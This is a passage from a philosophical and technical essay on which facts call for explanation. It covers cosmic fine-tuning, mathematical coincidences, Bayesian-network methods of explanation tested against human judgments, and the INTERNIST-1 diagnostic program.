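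Another objection is that people could only have observed a universe that allows life, so they learn nothing from observing one. Fumagalli answers that the evidence is the discovery that only a narrow range of values for the physical constants allows life. Physicists might have discovered that almost any values would allow it, so their existence did not guarantee this finding.

Craig Callender objects that the demand for explanation is itself mistaken. *Measures, Explanations and the Past* (Callender 2004) defends the view he took in his dispute with Price, that leaving a special initial condition unexplained does not always make a theory much worse, and offers it as a way of thinking about such conditions in every science. Fumagalli reports that Callender asked whether every model of the universe will count as deficient until physics explains why there is something rather than nothing. John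 Norton and Adolf Grünbaum have made related objections, pointing out that every explanation has to start from something unexplained and that the constants may be as good a starting point as a designer or a collection of universes.

Fumagalli agrees that explanations must stop somewhere, but replies that this doesn't show they should stop at the constants. He also denies that defenders of the argument need a general test for which facts require explanation. They need only show that this fact is extremely improbable by chance and that some plausible hypothesis would make it much less improbable. He borrows from the cosmologist Luke Barnes the example of a burglar who enters the correct 12-digit code. Nobody would accept that the burglar had guessed it, since the chance of that is one in a trillion.

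This reply works against the claim that fine-tuning needs no explanation merely because something must go unexplained. It does much less to show that fine-tuning is improbable. We know how many 12-digit codes there are and that burglars sometimes steal or buy them, but we have no such knowledge about physical constants. Baras cites the physicist Lee Smolin's estimate that the probability of a universe with life is 1 in 10²²⁹, while Parfit said only that fewer than one in a billion billion possible initial conditions would have allowed life. There is no tested way to calculate either figure.

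Defenders also have to say why life is special. The philosopher Cory Juhl pointed out that a pebble in someone's back yard also depends on a huge number of facts for its existence, yet nobody uses it to argue for other universes. Fumagalli suggests that intelligent life is valuable in a way that pebbles are not. On Baras's account, however, value matters only if some hypothesis would lead us to expect valuable results. A designer might prefer life to pebbles, but a vast collection of universes or an undiscovered law of physics would give us no reason to expect one over the other because of its value. Fumagalli replies that whatever supports one alternative to chance supports the alternatives as a group. That is true, but the support would then depend on how plausible a designer was to begin with.

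Fumagalli's defence therefore shows that fine-tuning is worth trying to explain, and that Callender's general point about explanations having to stop somewhere does not settle the matter. But the defence does not give fine-tuning the kind of support that the coin case has.

### Mathematical coincidences

Mathematical truths are a different kind of test, because they could not have been otherwise and so cannot literally be due to chance. Yet some of them seem to need explaining. Baras's *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?* takes an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. The digits 1 to 9 on a calculator form a three-by-three square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. All 16 such numbers are divisible by 37.

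A person could prove this by doing 16 divisions, but she would still wonder why it was so. The explanation is that the digits along any such line are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The six-digit number is then:

100,001a + 10,010(a + d) + 1,100(a + 2d) = 111,111a + 12,210d

Every such number is a sum of multiples of 111,111 and 12,210, which are both divisible by 37, so it is divisible by 37 too. Dividing each of the 16 numbers by 37 makes the result look like a coincidence, but the algebra shows that it isn't. By contrast, hardly anyone wonders why 5 × 8,965 is 44,825.

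Most writers on the subject have assumed that a fact needs explaining only if it was improbable. The calculator result would then need no explanation. It follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it has a probability of 1 in standard probability theory, as does the sum that equals 1/89. Baras replies in part that a probability of 1 describes the confidence of an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of her beliefs at once. Before calculating, a real person who hears about the 16 numbers should not be at all confident that 37 divides them all. If she treated them as independent random numbers, she would put the chance at about 1 in 10²⁵.

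He also rejects the assumption itself. Suppose someone hears from a trustworthy friend that a coin in the next room always alternates between heads and tails. When she tosses it, she will expect it to alternate, but its behaviour will still need explaining. Contraction does not easily handle this example, because her friend's word makes the alternation probable even if she sets aside everything she has seen the coin do. To make it improbable again, she would have to set aside the testimony too, and Baras sees no principled reason to return to that earlier state of belief.

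The calculator numbers make people curious and give them reason to expect an explanation, but they do not seem to cast doubt on anything. Nobody who learns about them has to give up a belief about arithmetic. The alternating coin, by contrast, gives people a reason to stop believing that it is fair. Baras thinks the difference may arise only because nothing people believe about arithmetic implies that the calculator result is a coincidence.

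The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes reasoning that does go further. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), he proposes a "no-coincidence principle": whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. One of his examples is that e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, which number theorists can explain. Gowers also uses the principle to argue that the digits of π show no bias in the long run. If the digit 7 eventually stopped appearing, there would have to be a reason, and that reason would almost certainly have left some trace in the trillions of digits computed so far. So he concludes that the 7s never stop. Here, as with the monkey, the lack of a likely explanation is a reason to disbelieve the supposed fact.

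Gowers bases his principle on experience of mathematics, which fits Baras's view. Mathematicians can often confirm a suspected reason by finding a proof, so Bhogal's charge of circularity is less worrying here. Gowers also reports a remark by Don Zagier that links the need for explanation to surprise. Zagier thinks many problems in number theory are hard because the statement to be proved is exactly what one would expect. If a fact is unsurprising, there may be no special reason for it, and so no easy proof.

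"Outrageous" is a matter of judgment, and in 2025 Eric Neyman tried to replace it with something exact, a conjecture published in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n binary digits into strings of the same length and never turn two strings into the same one. Some of these circuits never turn a string that ends in n zeros into another string that ends in n zeros. If a circuit shuffled strings at random, the probability of this would be about e to the power −2ⁿ, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ when n is 10. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with this property has some structure that accounts for it, which a fast program could check if given a short hint. The program must accept some hint for every such circuit, but for 99% of random circuits it must accept none. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture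 would amount to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The Center wants to explain why trained neural networks perform so much better than random ones, and it would be less confident that such explanations exist if the conjecture proved false.

A small coincidence need not have a reason. Hilton and other defenders of the conjecture say they want to rely on the complexity of a statement rather than on mathematicians' taste. About a thousand statements take 10 bits to specify. If each describes something that ought to happen 1% of the time, about ten will be true, and these need no special reason. The principle applies only when such coincidences are much more frequent than this. The proposal resembles using short descriptions to define patterns, and it replaces the question of what looks striking with one that people can sometimes answer by counting.

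### Field's challenge

Field's argument concerns mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical facts exist independently of minds and do not cause anything. As Baras reconstructs the argument, the close agreement between mathematicians' beliefs and these facts is striking, but Platonists seem unable to explain it because neither influences the other. Field concluded that this is a reason to reject Platonism. Sharon Street has argued similarly against the view that moral facts are independent of minds.

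Some philosophers reply that the agreement between mathematicians' beliefs and the mathematical facts needs no further explanation. They argue that the facts need no explanation because they could not have been otherwise, and that history and psychology can explain the beliefs. The philosopher Sharon Berry objects that necessary facts can need explaining. Mathematicians noticed that 196,883, a number associated with a vast algebraic object called the monster group, is one less than a number that appears in an apparently unrelated part of number theory. They looked for a connection and eventually found one.

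Baras thinks Berry's example shows only that a mathematical fact can give people reason to expect an explanation, whereas Field needs a fact that gives them reason to reject a theory. But one of Baras's own suggestions implies that this gap may be smaller than it looks. If there is reason to think that a fact has an explanation, there is also some reason to doubt any theory on which it has none. The apparent coincidence involving 196,883 overturned no theory because no theory implied that it was a coincidence. If Field is right, Platonism does imply that the agreement between mathematicians' beliefs and the mathematical facts is a coincidence.

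Gowers's argument about π also shows that the lack of a likely explanation can count against a mathematical claim. But the argument relies on long experience of finding reasons for coincidences within mathematics. People have plenty of experience of explaining how someone comes to be right about a subject. Usually the facts affected her senses, her instruments or somebody who told her. All of that experience concerns facts that can cause things, and Platonists deny that mathematical facts can.

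## Separating the facts to be explained from the facts that can explain them

Someone who asks why her lawn is wet has usually noticed other things as well, and some of them may belong in the answer. Nielsen and colleagues allowed for this by sorting the variables in a Bayesian network into three sets:

- O contains everything the person has observed.
- E, the explanandum, is the part of O that she wants explained. The rest of O is background.
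- H contains the variables that may appear in an explanation. They can be background observations or variables that nobody has observed.

An explanation gives values to variables in H, and those values must agree with what the person has observed. Suppose the lawn's owner has seen both the rain and the wet grass but asks only about the grass. Then O contains rain and wet grass, E contains only wet grass, and H contains rain and the sprinkler. A program has to work out whether the rain is relevant to the wet grass, and whether knowing about the sprinkler would add anything.

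### Two ways of losing the background

Pearl's method, Most Probable Explanation, treats every observation as a fact to be explained and none as background. It then finds the most probable values of all the other variables. In the lawn example, the only other variable is whether the sprinkler ran. Given rain and wet grass, the probability that it ran is 0.11, so the method's explanation is that the sprinkler was off. The sprinkler probably was off, but that explains neither the rain nor the wet grass.

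Other methods explain only the wet grass and average over the rain, as though the owner didn't know whether it had rained. They also exclude the rain as a possible explanation. That leaves the sprinkler, which looks like an excellent explanation because it removes 1.66 of the 1.79 bits of surprise, even though it probably didn't run. If these methods instead treated the rain as background knowledge, the wet grass would have only 0.14 bits of surprise, and the sprinkler would remove 0.12 of them.

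| Treatment of the rain | Surprise value to be reduced | Explanation | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of the explanandum | 2.46 | the sprinkler was off | −0.01 |
| averaged away | 1.79 | the sprinkler ran | 1.66 |
| background that cannot be an explanation | 0.14 | the sprinkler ran | 0.12 |
| background that can be an explanation | 1.79 | it rained | 1.65 |

Only the last row has the answer most people would give. To get that answer, a method has to temporarily leave out the rain and measure how much it contributes.

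A method that ranks explanations only by their probability given all the observations produces the same ranking whichever observations are to be explained. The probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.11 whether the owner asks about the grass, the rain or both. Nielsen and colleagues raised this objection to the explanation tree, an older method by Flores and colleagues. Its users can enter the rain as a known condition, but the result is the same as if they had added it to the explanandum. The choice of what to explain affects the ranking only if the method measures how much an explanation raises the probability of E in particular.

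### Whether the wet grass needs no explanation or already has one

Gärdenfors ruled out explanations that the person already knows. The owner knows it rained, so the rain cannot explain the wet grass to her, but because she knows, the wet grass hardly surprises her. This could mean that the wet grass needs no explanation, or that it already has one.

Suppose the owner has seen no rain, but her dog comes in with wet paws, which happens 98% of the time when the grass is wet and 4% of the time when it is dry. The wet paws raise the probability of wet grass from 0.29 to 0.909. When she looks outside, the surprise value of the wet grass is 0.14 bits, the same as if she had seen the rain, but she has no idea why the grass is wet. So it seems better to say that the owner who saw the rain already has an explanation. We cannot tell this from the surprise value alone, because it is the same for the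 owner who saw only the dog.

The wet paws also make it risky to keep every other observation in the background, as Chajewska and Halpern do when they contract a person's beliefs. With the wet paws in the background, learning that it rained raises the probability of wet grass from 0.909 to 0.996, which removes only 0.13 bits of surprise, compared with 1.65 bits when the paws are left out. Yet the rain explains the wet grass equally well in both cases. A fair measure would therefore have to set aside both the fact to be explained and its observed effects.

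Halpern and Pearl adopted Gärdenfors's rule and considered the objection that people ordinarily say a fact they have just discovered explains something, even though they know the fact by then. They replied that the fact is an explanation relative to what the person knew before discovering it. This reply works for someone who puzzles over the wet grass and then hears about the rain, but not for the owner who watched the rain first, because she never knew about the wet grass without also knowing about the rain.

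Their rule also has the awkward result that someone who is baffled and someone who understands completely can both be left without an explanation. In one of their examples, a television has sound but no picture. The viewer can name only one cause, a faulty tube, but she knows that pictures sometimes vanish for mysterious reasons, so nothing counts as a full explanation. In another, someone knows about all the storms and rain that led to a forest fire in June. Nothing counts as an explanation for her either, "because the agent already knows why there was a fire".

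Halpern later relaxed the rule. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern 2024) uses the version from his 2016 book, in which a known cause can be an explanation, but only a trivial one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass 2025) keeps this distinction while extending the definition to other ways of representing causes. An explanation is nontrivial only if the person, after observing the explanandum, still considers it possible that the explanation is false.

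Suppose, for simplicity, that rain always wets the lawn and so does the sprinkler. Under the newer definition, rain is a trivial explanation of the wet grass for the owner who saw the rain, which matches the idea that she already has an explanation. But the sprinkler also counts as an explanation, and a nontrivial one, since she doesn't know whether it ran. A program that reported only nontrivial explanations would therefore report the sprinkler. Halpern also ranks explanations by probability, which would show her that the sprinkler probably didn't run.

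A known fact can also shorten an explanation. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. For someone who knows about the lightning, the match alone explains the fire, and adding the lightning would break the rule against unnecessary parts. Oddly, the match also counts as a trivial explanation, because anyone who knows that a fire needs both can infer the match from the fire.

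Chajewska and Halpern had taken a different approach, letting an explanation include known facts as long as the person did not already know all of it. A visitor might have watched the rain but think there is only an even chance that rain reaches the grass under a large tree. For her, "it rained, and rain reaches the grass there" has a probability of one half, so it qualifies as an explanation even though she already knew the first part. It does not qualify for the owner, who knows both parts.

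### Explaining a fact and explaining a belief

Wet grass can explain why someone thinks it rained, but not why it rained. Chajewska and Halpern proposed a way to represent this difference. They start with a causal network and replace each variable with the person's belief about that variable. They also replace the arrows with undirected lines, because either of two connected beliefs can lead to the other. Someone who sees a storm will infer that the barometer has fallen, and someone who sees the barometer fall will infer a storm.

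The conversion also adds a line between any two causes of the same effect, so in the lawn example it connects rain with the sprinkler. Neither affects the other, but when the owner of a wet lawn learns that it rained, she stops suspecting the sprinkler. The rain explains her change of belief but not why the sprinkler was off.

If the lines in a network of beliefs had no direction, two beliefs could explain each other. Chajewska and Halpern avoid this by tracing beliefs back to something outside the network, such as seeing a storm or hearing a doctor's diagnosis.

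The same observation can be an explanandum for one question and an explanans for another. A doctor who asks a diagnostic program why it rated a disease as likely wants to hear about the symptoms, whereas a patient who asks why she has those symptoms wants to hear about the disease. The doctor's question is about a belief, and programs that give advice often have to answer such questions. Chajewska and Halpern cite experiments from 1992 in which medical students trusted a diagnostic program more when it explained its diagnosis. The students were also more confident about disagreeing with the program when its explanation failed to account for some aspects of the case.

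*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) presents a more recent method for questions about beliefs and evaluates it in medicine. The method links all the available evidence to a conclusion through a series of inference steps and describes the strength of each argument in words. Every observation is a potential reason for the conclusion, so nobody has to choose one as the explanandum.

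### The causal explanation tree

For questions about facts, Nielsen and colleagues devised an algorithm called the causal explanation tree. It starts with the explanandum, the background observations and a list of variables that might explain the explanandum. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each variable that nobody has observed, calculate how probable the explanandum would be if someone set the variable to each of its possible values.
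2. Compare each of these probabilities with their average, take the logarithm of the ratio, and combine the logarithms into one score. Values that contribute more to the probability of the explanandum get more weight.
3. Put the variable with the highest score at the root of the tree, with a branch for each value.
4. On each branch, assume that someone has set the variable to that value, and look for the next variable.
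5. Stop when no remaining variable scores above a chosen threshold.

The score is a version of Ay and Polani's measure of causal information flow. A variable with no causal influence on the fact to be explained scores zero, as the barometer did for the storm. The wet paws therefore could not explain the wet grass.

Suppose first that the owner has observed only the wet grass. Rain scores 0.62 bits and the sprinkler 0.26, so rain goes at the root. On the branch where it rained, the sprinkler scores less than 0.001 bits, and with a threshold of 0.01 the branch ends there. On the branch where it did not rain, the sprinkler scores 1.35 bits, so the tree divides again. The finished tree has three explanations, each labelled with the number of bits by which it lowers the surprise value:

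| Branch | Bits removed |
|---|---|
| it rained | 1.65 |
| it did not rain, and the sprinkler ran | 1.63 |
| it did not rain, and the sprinkler was off | −2.54 |

The negative label means that the wet grass would be even more surprising if neither had happened.

Now suppose that she has also observed the rain. The algorithm keeps the rain in the background while it scores the sprinkler, which again gets less than 0.001 bits. But to score the rain, it removes the rain from the background and compares the probability of wet grass given rain, 0.909, with the original 0.29. The rain scores 1.65 bits and becomes the whole explanation. It can explain a fact that the owner fully expected because the algorithm in effect contracts two beliefs, the wet grass and the rain, where Gärdenfors contracted only the wet grass.

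In a medical example by Nielsen and colleagues, a patient who smokes is short of breath, and the doctor wants to explain only the breathlessness. The causal explanation tree can use smoking as part of the explanation, and it identifies bronchitis as the largest factor. The older explanation tree has to treat smoking as another fact to explain, and its best explanation is that the patient's X-ray is normal.

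The method can miss explanations because it chooses variables one at a time. Yuan and colleagues tested it on their circuit of four gates, in which current can flow if gate A is defective, or if B is defective together with either C or D. The algorithm started with A and then added C, so it missed both combinations with B. They also object that each explanation has to include everything on its branch of the tree. For example, an explanation that attributes a patient's breathlessness to tuberculosis also has to include the fact that she has neither bronchitis nor lung cancer.

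### Most Relevant Explanation

Yuan and colleagues searched for whole combinations instead. In their method, Most Relevant Explanation, the user marks some variables as targets, such as the diseases a patient might have. An explanation can give values to some or all of the targets. The method selects the explanation with the highest generalized Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the evidence favours it.

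In the lawn example, when only wet grass is observed, rain alone has the highest score, 6.7. The method doesn't add the sprinkler because, once it has rained, the sprinkler raises the probability of wet grass only from 0.9 to 0.99, a ratio of 1.1. Yuan and colleagues call this ratio a conditional Bayes factor. They proved that an extra detail cannot improve an explanation unless this factor exceeds the overall probability of the explanandum divided by its probability if the existing explanation is false. Here that threshold is 0.29 / 0.135, or about 2.1, so the sprinkler is left out. In the circuit example, a defect in gate A scores 39.4 by itself but only 1.03 once the explanation includes defects in B and C.

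The method has no category for background observations. Its design assumes that the evidence a user enters is what needs explaining, and a variable cannot be both evidence and a possible explanation. If the user enters both rain and wet grass as evidence, the rain can no longer count as an explanation, even though Yuan and colleagues called it "an excellent explanation" of the wet grass. That leaves only the sprinkler, which scores 1.1. On the scale they borrow from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a score between 1 and 3 is barely worth mentioning. Building the rain into the network as a certainty would not help, because they give a score of zero to anything that was certain beforehand.

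Treating the background as part of the explanandum did no harm to the sprinkler's score, because rain and the sprinkler are independent. It does more harm to the diagnosis of the breathless smoker. With the probabilities that Yuan and colleagues use for the medical network, bronchitis scores as follows:

| Treatment of the smoking | Score for bronchitis |
|---|---|
| averaged away | 6.1 |
| part of the explanandum | 9.0 |
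| background | 4.9 |

Bronchitis gets the 9.0 partly because people with bronchitis are more likely to smoke. The method therefore treats the smoking as something the disease explains, even though smoking contributes to bronchitis. The method could avoid this fairly easily. Yuan and colleagues show that the score for several pieces of evidence is the product of a factor for the first piece and a factor for each later piece given the earlier ones. Here the factors are 1.83 for the smoking and 4.9 for the breathlessness given the smoking. Dropping the first factor would treat the smoking as background.

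The score has no causal direction either. Yuan and colleagues left it out deliberately, because causes are unknown in many fields and some good answers to why-questions concern beliefs. But with wet grass as a target and rain as the evidence, wet grass would score 24.5 as an explanation of the rain, much higher than rain scores as an explanation of the wet grass. Nielsen and colleagues applied an earlier form of the method to the drug that makes recovery less likely. Taking the drug scored 1.25 as an explanation of recovery, because more men than women took it and men recover more often regardless of the drug. The causal explanation tree instead gave higher labels to the branches where the patient had not taken the drug.

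A high score does not mean that the explanandum was surprising, although the two go together in an example that Yuan and colleagues take from Solomon Shimony. Mr Smith will go hiking if he is healthy and will probably stay at home if he is not. The probability that he survives his holiday is 0.94. If he survives, the best explanation is that he was healthy, which scores only 1.3. If he dies, the best explanation is that he was unhealthy and went hiking anyway, which scores 36. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to his survival being unsurprising and so not really needing explanation. On the lawn, however, rain scores 6.7 whether it falls on 20% of nights or 90%, even though people in the wetter climate expect the grass to be wet.

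### Testing the methods on people

Supporters of these methods had mostly defended them by appealing to their own judgments about particular examples. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) compared four methods with other people's judgments. They used the circuit and a network with the same structure as the drug example, and turned each into stories about diseases in aliens or the ecology of lakes. In one story based on the circuit, an alien has a fever that requires two proteins. One disease produces both, while other diseases produce one each.

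In the first experiment, people read how common each possible cause was and how the causes worked, then wrote down the single best explanation. Pacer and colleagues recruited 188 people online and analysed answers from the 109 who followed the instructions and passed the reading checks. In the circuit stories, 43% gave the combination of B and C, and 40% gave A. In the alien version of the drug network, the most common answer was that the alien had a genetic risk factor and had not received a vaccine. Across both versions of that network, 73% gave this answer or its equivalent.

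In the second experiment, 165 of the 245 people recruited passed the checks. They used a slider to rate ready-made explanations from very bad to very good, with 13 explanations for the circuit and 6 for the other network. Pacer and colleagues then measured how much each method's ranking overlapped with each person's. The highest possible scores were 7 for the circuit and 3.5 for the other network.

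| Method | Correlation with written answers: circuit | Correlation: drug network | Overlap with ratings: circuit | Overlap: drug network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Most Probable Explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |

The two methods that rank explanations only by their probability given the evidence did worst in both experiments. The overlap scores make the methods look more similar than they are, because even a random ranking with no ties would average about 4.85 for the circuit and 2.53 for the other network. The explanation tree hardly did better than a random ranking. The causal explanation tree got about a third of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one for the circuit, and about halfway for the other network.

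The evidence is weaker for the circuit. The two better correlations there fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.074. The causal explanation tree also gave the same top score to all 38 combinations of defects that guarantee a current. Its overlap with people's ratings was higher than that of Most Relevant Explanation only because of how Pacer and colleagues counted ties.

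The table's figures for the causal explanation tree use its scoring method without its step-by-step search. Adding the search lowered its correlation with the written answers from 0.22 to 0.06 for the circuit and from 0.93 to 0.77 for the other network. A tree that starts with A cannot offer B and C as a separate explanation, yet people were almost evenly divided between that explanation and A. This supports Yuan and colleagues' objection to choosing variables one at a time.

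Pacer and colleagues defined the split between explanandum and background before describing the four methods, and noted that most methods require an explanation for every observation. But their experiments did not test the split, because each story contained only one observation, such as a fever, which was also the explanandum. The results therefore concern how people rank explanations when they have no background observations to use.

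Testing the split would need at least two observations. Experimenters could tell people that a patient smokes and is short of breath, then ask them to explain only the breathlessness. Some people might answer that she smokes, which they already know, and others might suggest bronchitis, which they would have to guess. People should avoid citing the smoking if Gärdenfors's rule describes how they use the word "explanation", but many should cite it if the causal explanation tree is a better description.

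### Background in recent logics of abduction

Logicians who study abduction usually separate the two kinds of fact when they state the problem. In *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026), an abduction problem consists of a background theory and a separate fact to be explained. A statement can explain the fact only if the theory and the statement together imply it. This condition works well if the theory includes the rule that rain wets grass and the fact to be explained is that the grass is wet. But if the theory also includes the fact that it rained, it already implies that the grass is wet, so every statement meets the condition, even one about a coin in another room. The paper's definition also requires the statement to be what it calls an abductive formula, and that requirement would have to rule out the statement about the coin.

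*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) makes the split partly a matter of degree. The explanandum is a selection of observations, each with a weight above 0 and up to 1 for how much it contributes to what needs explaining. The reasoner fully accepts every observation, so the weights don't measure certainty. The owner could give the wet grass a weight of 1 and the rain a weight of 0.1, or leave the rain out of the explanandum.

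This version of the logic does not yet represent relations between observations, and some puzzles depend on them. Nobody would wonder why Tim and Harry were jogging, and a row between friends is common. The listener wants an explanation because the two men went jogging together after the row, and separate weights for each observation cannot express that.

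## Deciding exactly what to explain

Tim's run after the row is puzzling only if the description mentions Harry. People have to put an observation into words before they can decide whether it needs explaining, and the words they choose can determine whether it does.

### Checking that the fact is a fact

In 1593, word spread that a seven-year-old boy in Silesia had grown a golden tooth. Jakob Horst, a professor of medicine at Helmstedt, wrote in a 1595 book that the tooth was partly natural and partly miraculous, and that God had sent it to console Christians threatened by the Turks. Other scholars wrote about the tooth and argued with one another. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle retold the story in his *History of Oracles* (1687). In his version, a goldsmith examined the tooth and found gold leaf skilfully applied to an ordinary one, but only after the scholars had written their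 books.

The psychologist Ray Hyman, who spent much of his career examining paranormal claims, turned this lesson into a rule that people should make sure there is something to explain before they try to explain it.

The rule matters most for surprising facts. Suppose a witness is right 99 times in 100, whether or not the thing she reports has happened. If she reports that the grass is wet, and the chance of that was 29% beforehand, the chance rises to about 98%. If she reports something that had a one in a million chance, the chance that it happened is only about one in ten thousand. When a reported fact conflicts with what people already believe, it seems to need explaining, but the conflict also gives them a reason to doubt the report.

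Gärdenfors's definition does not prevent people from trying to explain something false, because it starts from facts that a person already accepts. Horst accepted that the tooth was gold, so for him it had an enormous surprise value. If we reject the claim that the tooth was gold, we still have to explain why so many people believed it, and the gold leaf explains that very well.

### Readings and the pattern behind them

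Even genuine observations may be the wrong thing to explain. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward used the melting point of lead as an example. Someone who measures it carefully will take many readings, which will differ slightly because of impurities in the sample, quirks of the thermometer and small errors in reading the scale. She infers from them that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, though perhaps none of the readings was exactly that.

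Bogen and Woodward called the readings "data" and the melting point a "phenomenon". They argued that scientific theories explain phenomena but usually not data. A theory of how lead atoms hold together might explain why lead melts at 327 degrees while iron melts above 1,500. It could not explain why the fourth reading was half a degree too high, because that depended on a combination of local causes that may never occur again.

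This is good advice for most readings, but not all. If one reading came out at 290 degrees, the experimenter would want to know why, and the answer might be a cracked thermometer. Deciding which part of the data is the pattern and which is noise also takes judgment. Penzias and Wilson first treated the hiss in their antenna as a fault to get rid of, but it turned out to be the phenomenon.

### What the fact is compared with

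A why-question usually compares the fact with what Grimm called a foil, but people often leave the foil unstated. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of asking why Adam ate the apple. The question may mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. His hunger might answer the last question but not the other two. Van Fraassen called the list of alternatives the contrast class. On his account, a why-question arises only if the fact is true and the alternatives in its contrast class are false, so nobody could properly ask why the Silesian boy's tooth was gold.

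Peter Lipton proposed in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, people should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. For example, syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis when Smith, who never had syphilis, did not, but not why Jones developed it when another man with syphilis did not. This agrees with what Gärdenfors said about Nietzsche. The example also shows that the alternatives need not exclude each other, since Jones and Smith could both have fallen ill.

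Changing the contrast can create a need for explanation where there was none. The owner of the wet lawn saw the rain, so finding her grass wet rather than dry has a surprise value of only 0.14 bits. Suppose she then notices that her neighbour's lawn is dry. If that lawn has no sprinkler but otherwise gets wet in the same conditions as hers, the combination of her wet lawn and the neighbour's dry one has a surprise value of 3.46 bits. Learning that her own sprinkler had been on would only reduce this to 3.34 bits. She needs to know what kept the neighbour's lawn dry, perhaps a tarpaulin.

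If she had not known about the rain, the comparison would have given a different answer. The combination would have had a surprise value of 3.05 bits. Rain would raise that value, because it tends to wet both lawns, while the sprinkler would lower it to about half a bit.

### How much detail to include

The amount of detail in the fact to be explained matters as much as the contrast. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, Bhogal discusses an example from the philosopher Tamar Lando. A boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces off a piano on one balcony and then a piano on another, hitting the high A on both. Bhogal distinguishes the particular description, that the ball hit the high A on each piano, from the matching description, which says only that the two notes were the same.

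The ball's speed, angle and spin explain the particular description fairly well. They also account for the matching description, but much less satisfyingly, because the ball could have matched the notes in many other ways, for instance by hitting the low G on both pianos. Bhogal uses two measures to make this exact:

- **Precision** is the proportion of physically possible situations containing the proposed cause in which it explains the fact.
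- **Robustness** is the proportion of physically possible situations containing the fact in which the proposed cause explains it.

The ball's path explains the matching notes with high precision but almost no robustness. Bhogal calls a match a coincidence when even its best explanation is too specific in this way, which makes that explanation much worse than the explanation of the particulars.

*Explaining coincidences* (De Rizzo 2021) objects that the piano example may not be a coincidence, since hitting the first note helped cause the ball to hit the second. De Rizzo substitutes a toy aeroplane that splits in two, with each half hitting an A on a different piano. He also separates coincidence from surprise. If he washed his hands while the Queen was walking her dogs, that was a coincidence, but a boring one. Bhogal deals only with matches that people find striking, and leaves open what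 makes them so. His account therefore helps people judge an explanation they have already found, but not decide which matches to look into.

Birth records from London show how both the detail and the contrast can matter. John Arbuthnot, an eighteenth-century doctor, found that more boys than girls were born there in each of 82 years. Evolution favours equal numbers of men and women at maturity, and since more boys die young, more boys have to be born. This is a better explanation than one that traces the physical causes of every birth. Such an explanation is possible in principle, but as Bhogal recounts, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that it would make the pattern look like a gigantic coincidence.

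The table gives the surprise value of three descriptions of the births. It uses Bhogal's illustrative figures for one year and assumes about 20,000 births in each of the other years. One column assumes that boys and girls are equally likely, and the other assumes that 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, about the usual human ratio.

| Description | Equal chances | 105 boys to 100 girls |
|---|---|---|
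| exactly 10,341 boys and 10,113 girls among one year's births | 9.3 bits | 10.1 bits |
| more boys than girls in that year | 1 bit | almost 0 |
| more boys than girls in each of 82 years | 82 bits | 0.03 bits |

The same parish registers could give us three descriptions, of which only the third needs explaining. The first is that there were 10,341 boys rather than 10,340. That exact number was improbable, but the usual ratio of boys to girls does not make it any less surprising. The second is that boys outnumbered girls in a single year, which would happen about half the time by chance. The third is that boys outnumbered girls every year rather than in about half of them. Chance is not a believable explanation for that, and the usual ratio removes nearly all the surprise.

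### Scoring how much each finding needs explaining

Some computer programs make these choices explicit. INTERNIST-1 was a diagnostic program for the whole of internal medicine, which a team at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the 1970s. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe how they gave each of about 3,550 possible findings an "import" from 1 to 5. This score represents how strongly a doctor is compelled to explain the finding in any patient. A disease lost points for every finding it would leave unexplained:

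| Import | Meaning | Points lost if unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | usually unimportant and common in healthy people | 2 |
| 2 | sometimes important, but doctors can often ignore it | 6 |
| 3 | of medium importance | 10 |
| 4 | doctors can only rarely ignore it, for example as a false positive | 20 |
| 5 | one of the final diagnoses must explain it | 40 |

According to *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, a massively enlarged spleen had an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1. Failing to explain the spleen counted against a disease as much as failing to explain twenty findings like loss of appetite.

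A disease also gained points for the findings it would explain and lost points for expected findings that the patient did not have. When one disease was far enough ahead of the others, the program settled on it, crossed off the findings that disease explained, and started again with the rest. It stopped when every remaining finding had an import of 2 or less. This let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient without trying to explain everything at once. One patient had jaundice, chest pain, an enlarged thyroid and dozens of other findings. While the program was comparing two liver diseases, it set aside 15 of her findings, including the chest pain and the enlarged thyroid.

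Miller and his co-workers tested the program on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. It got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's doctors and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and treated the patient's low potassium as explained. But low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It made this mistake because its disease profiles did not distinguish the causes of a disease from its effects.

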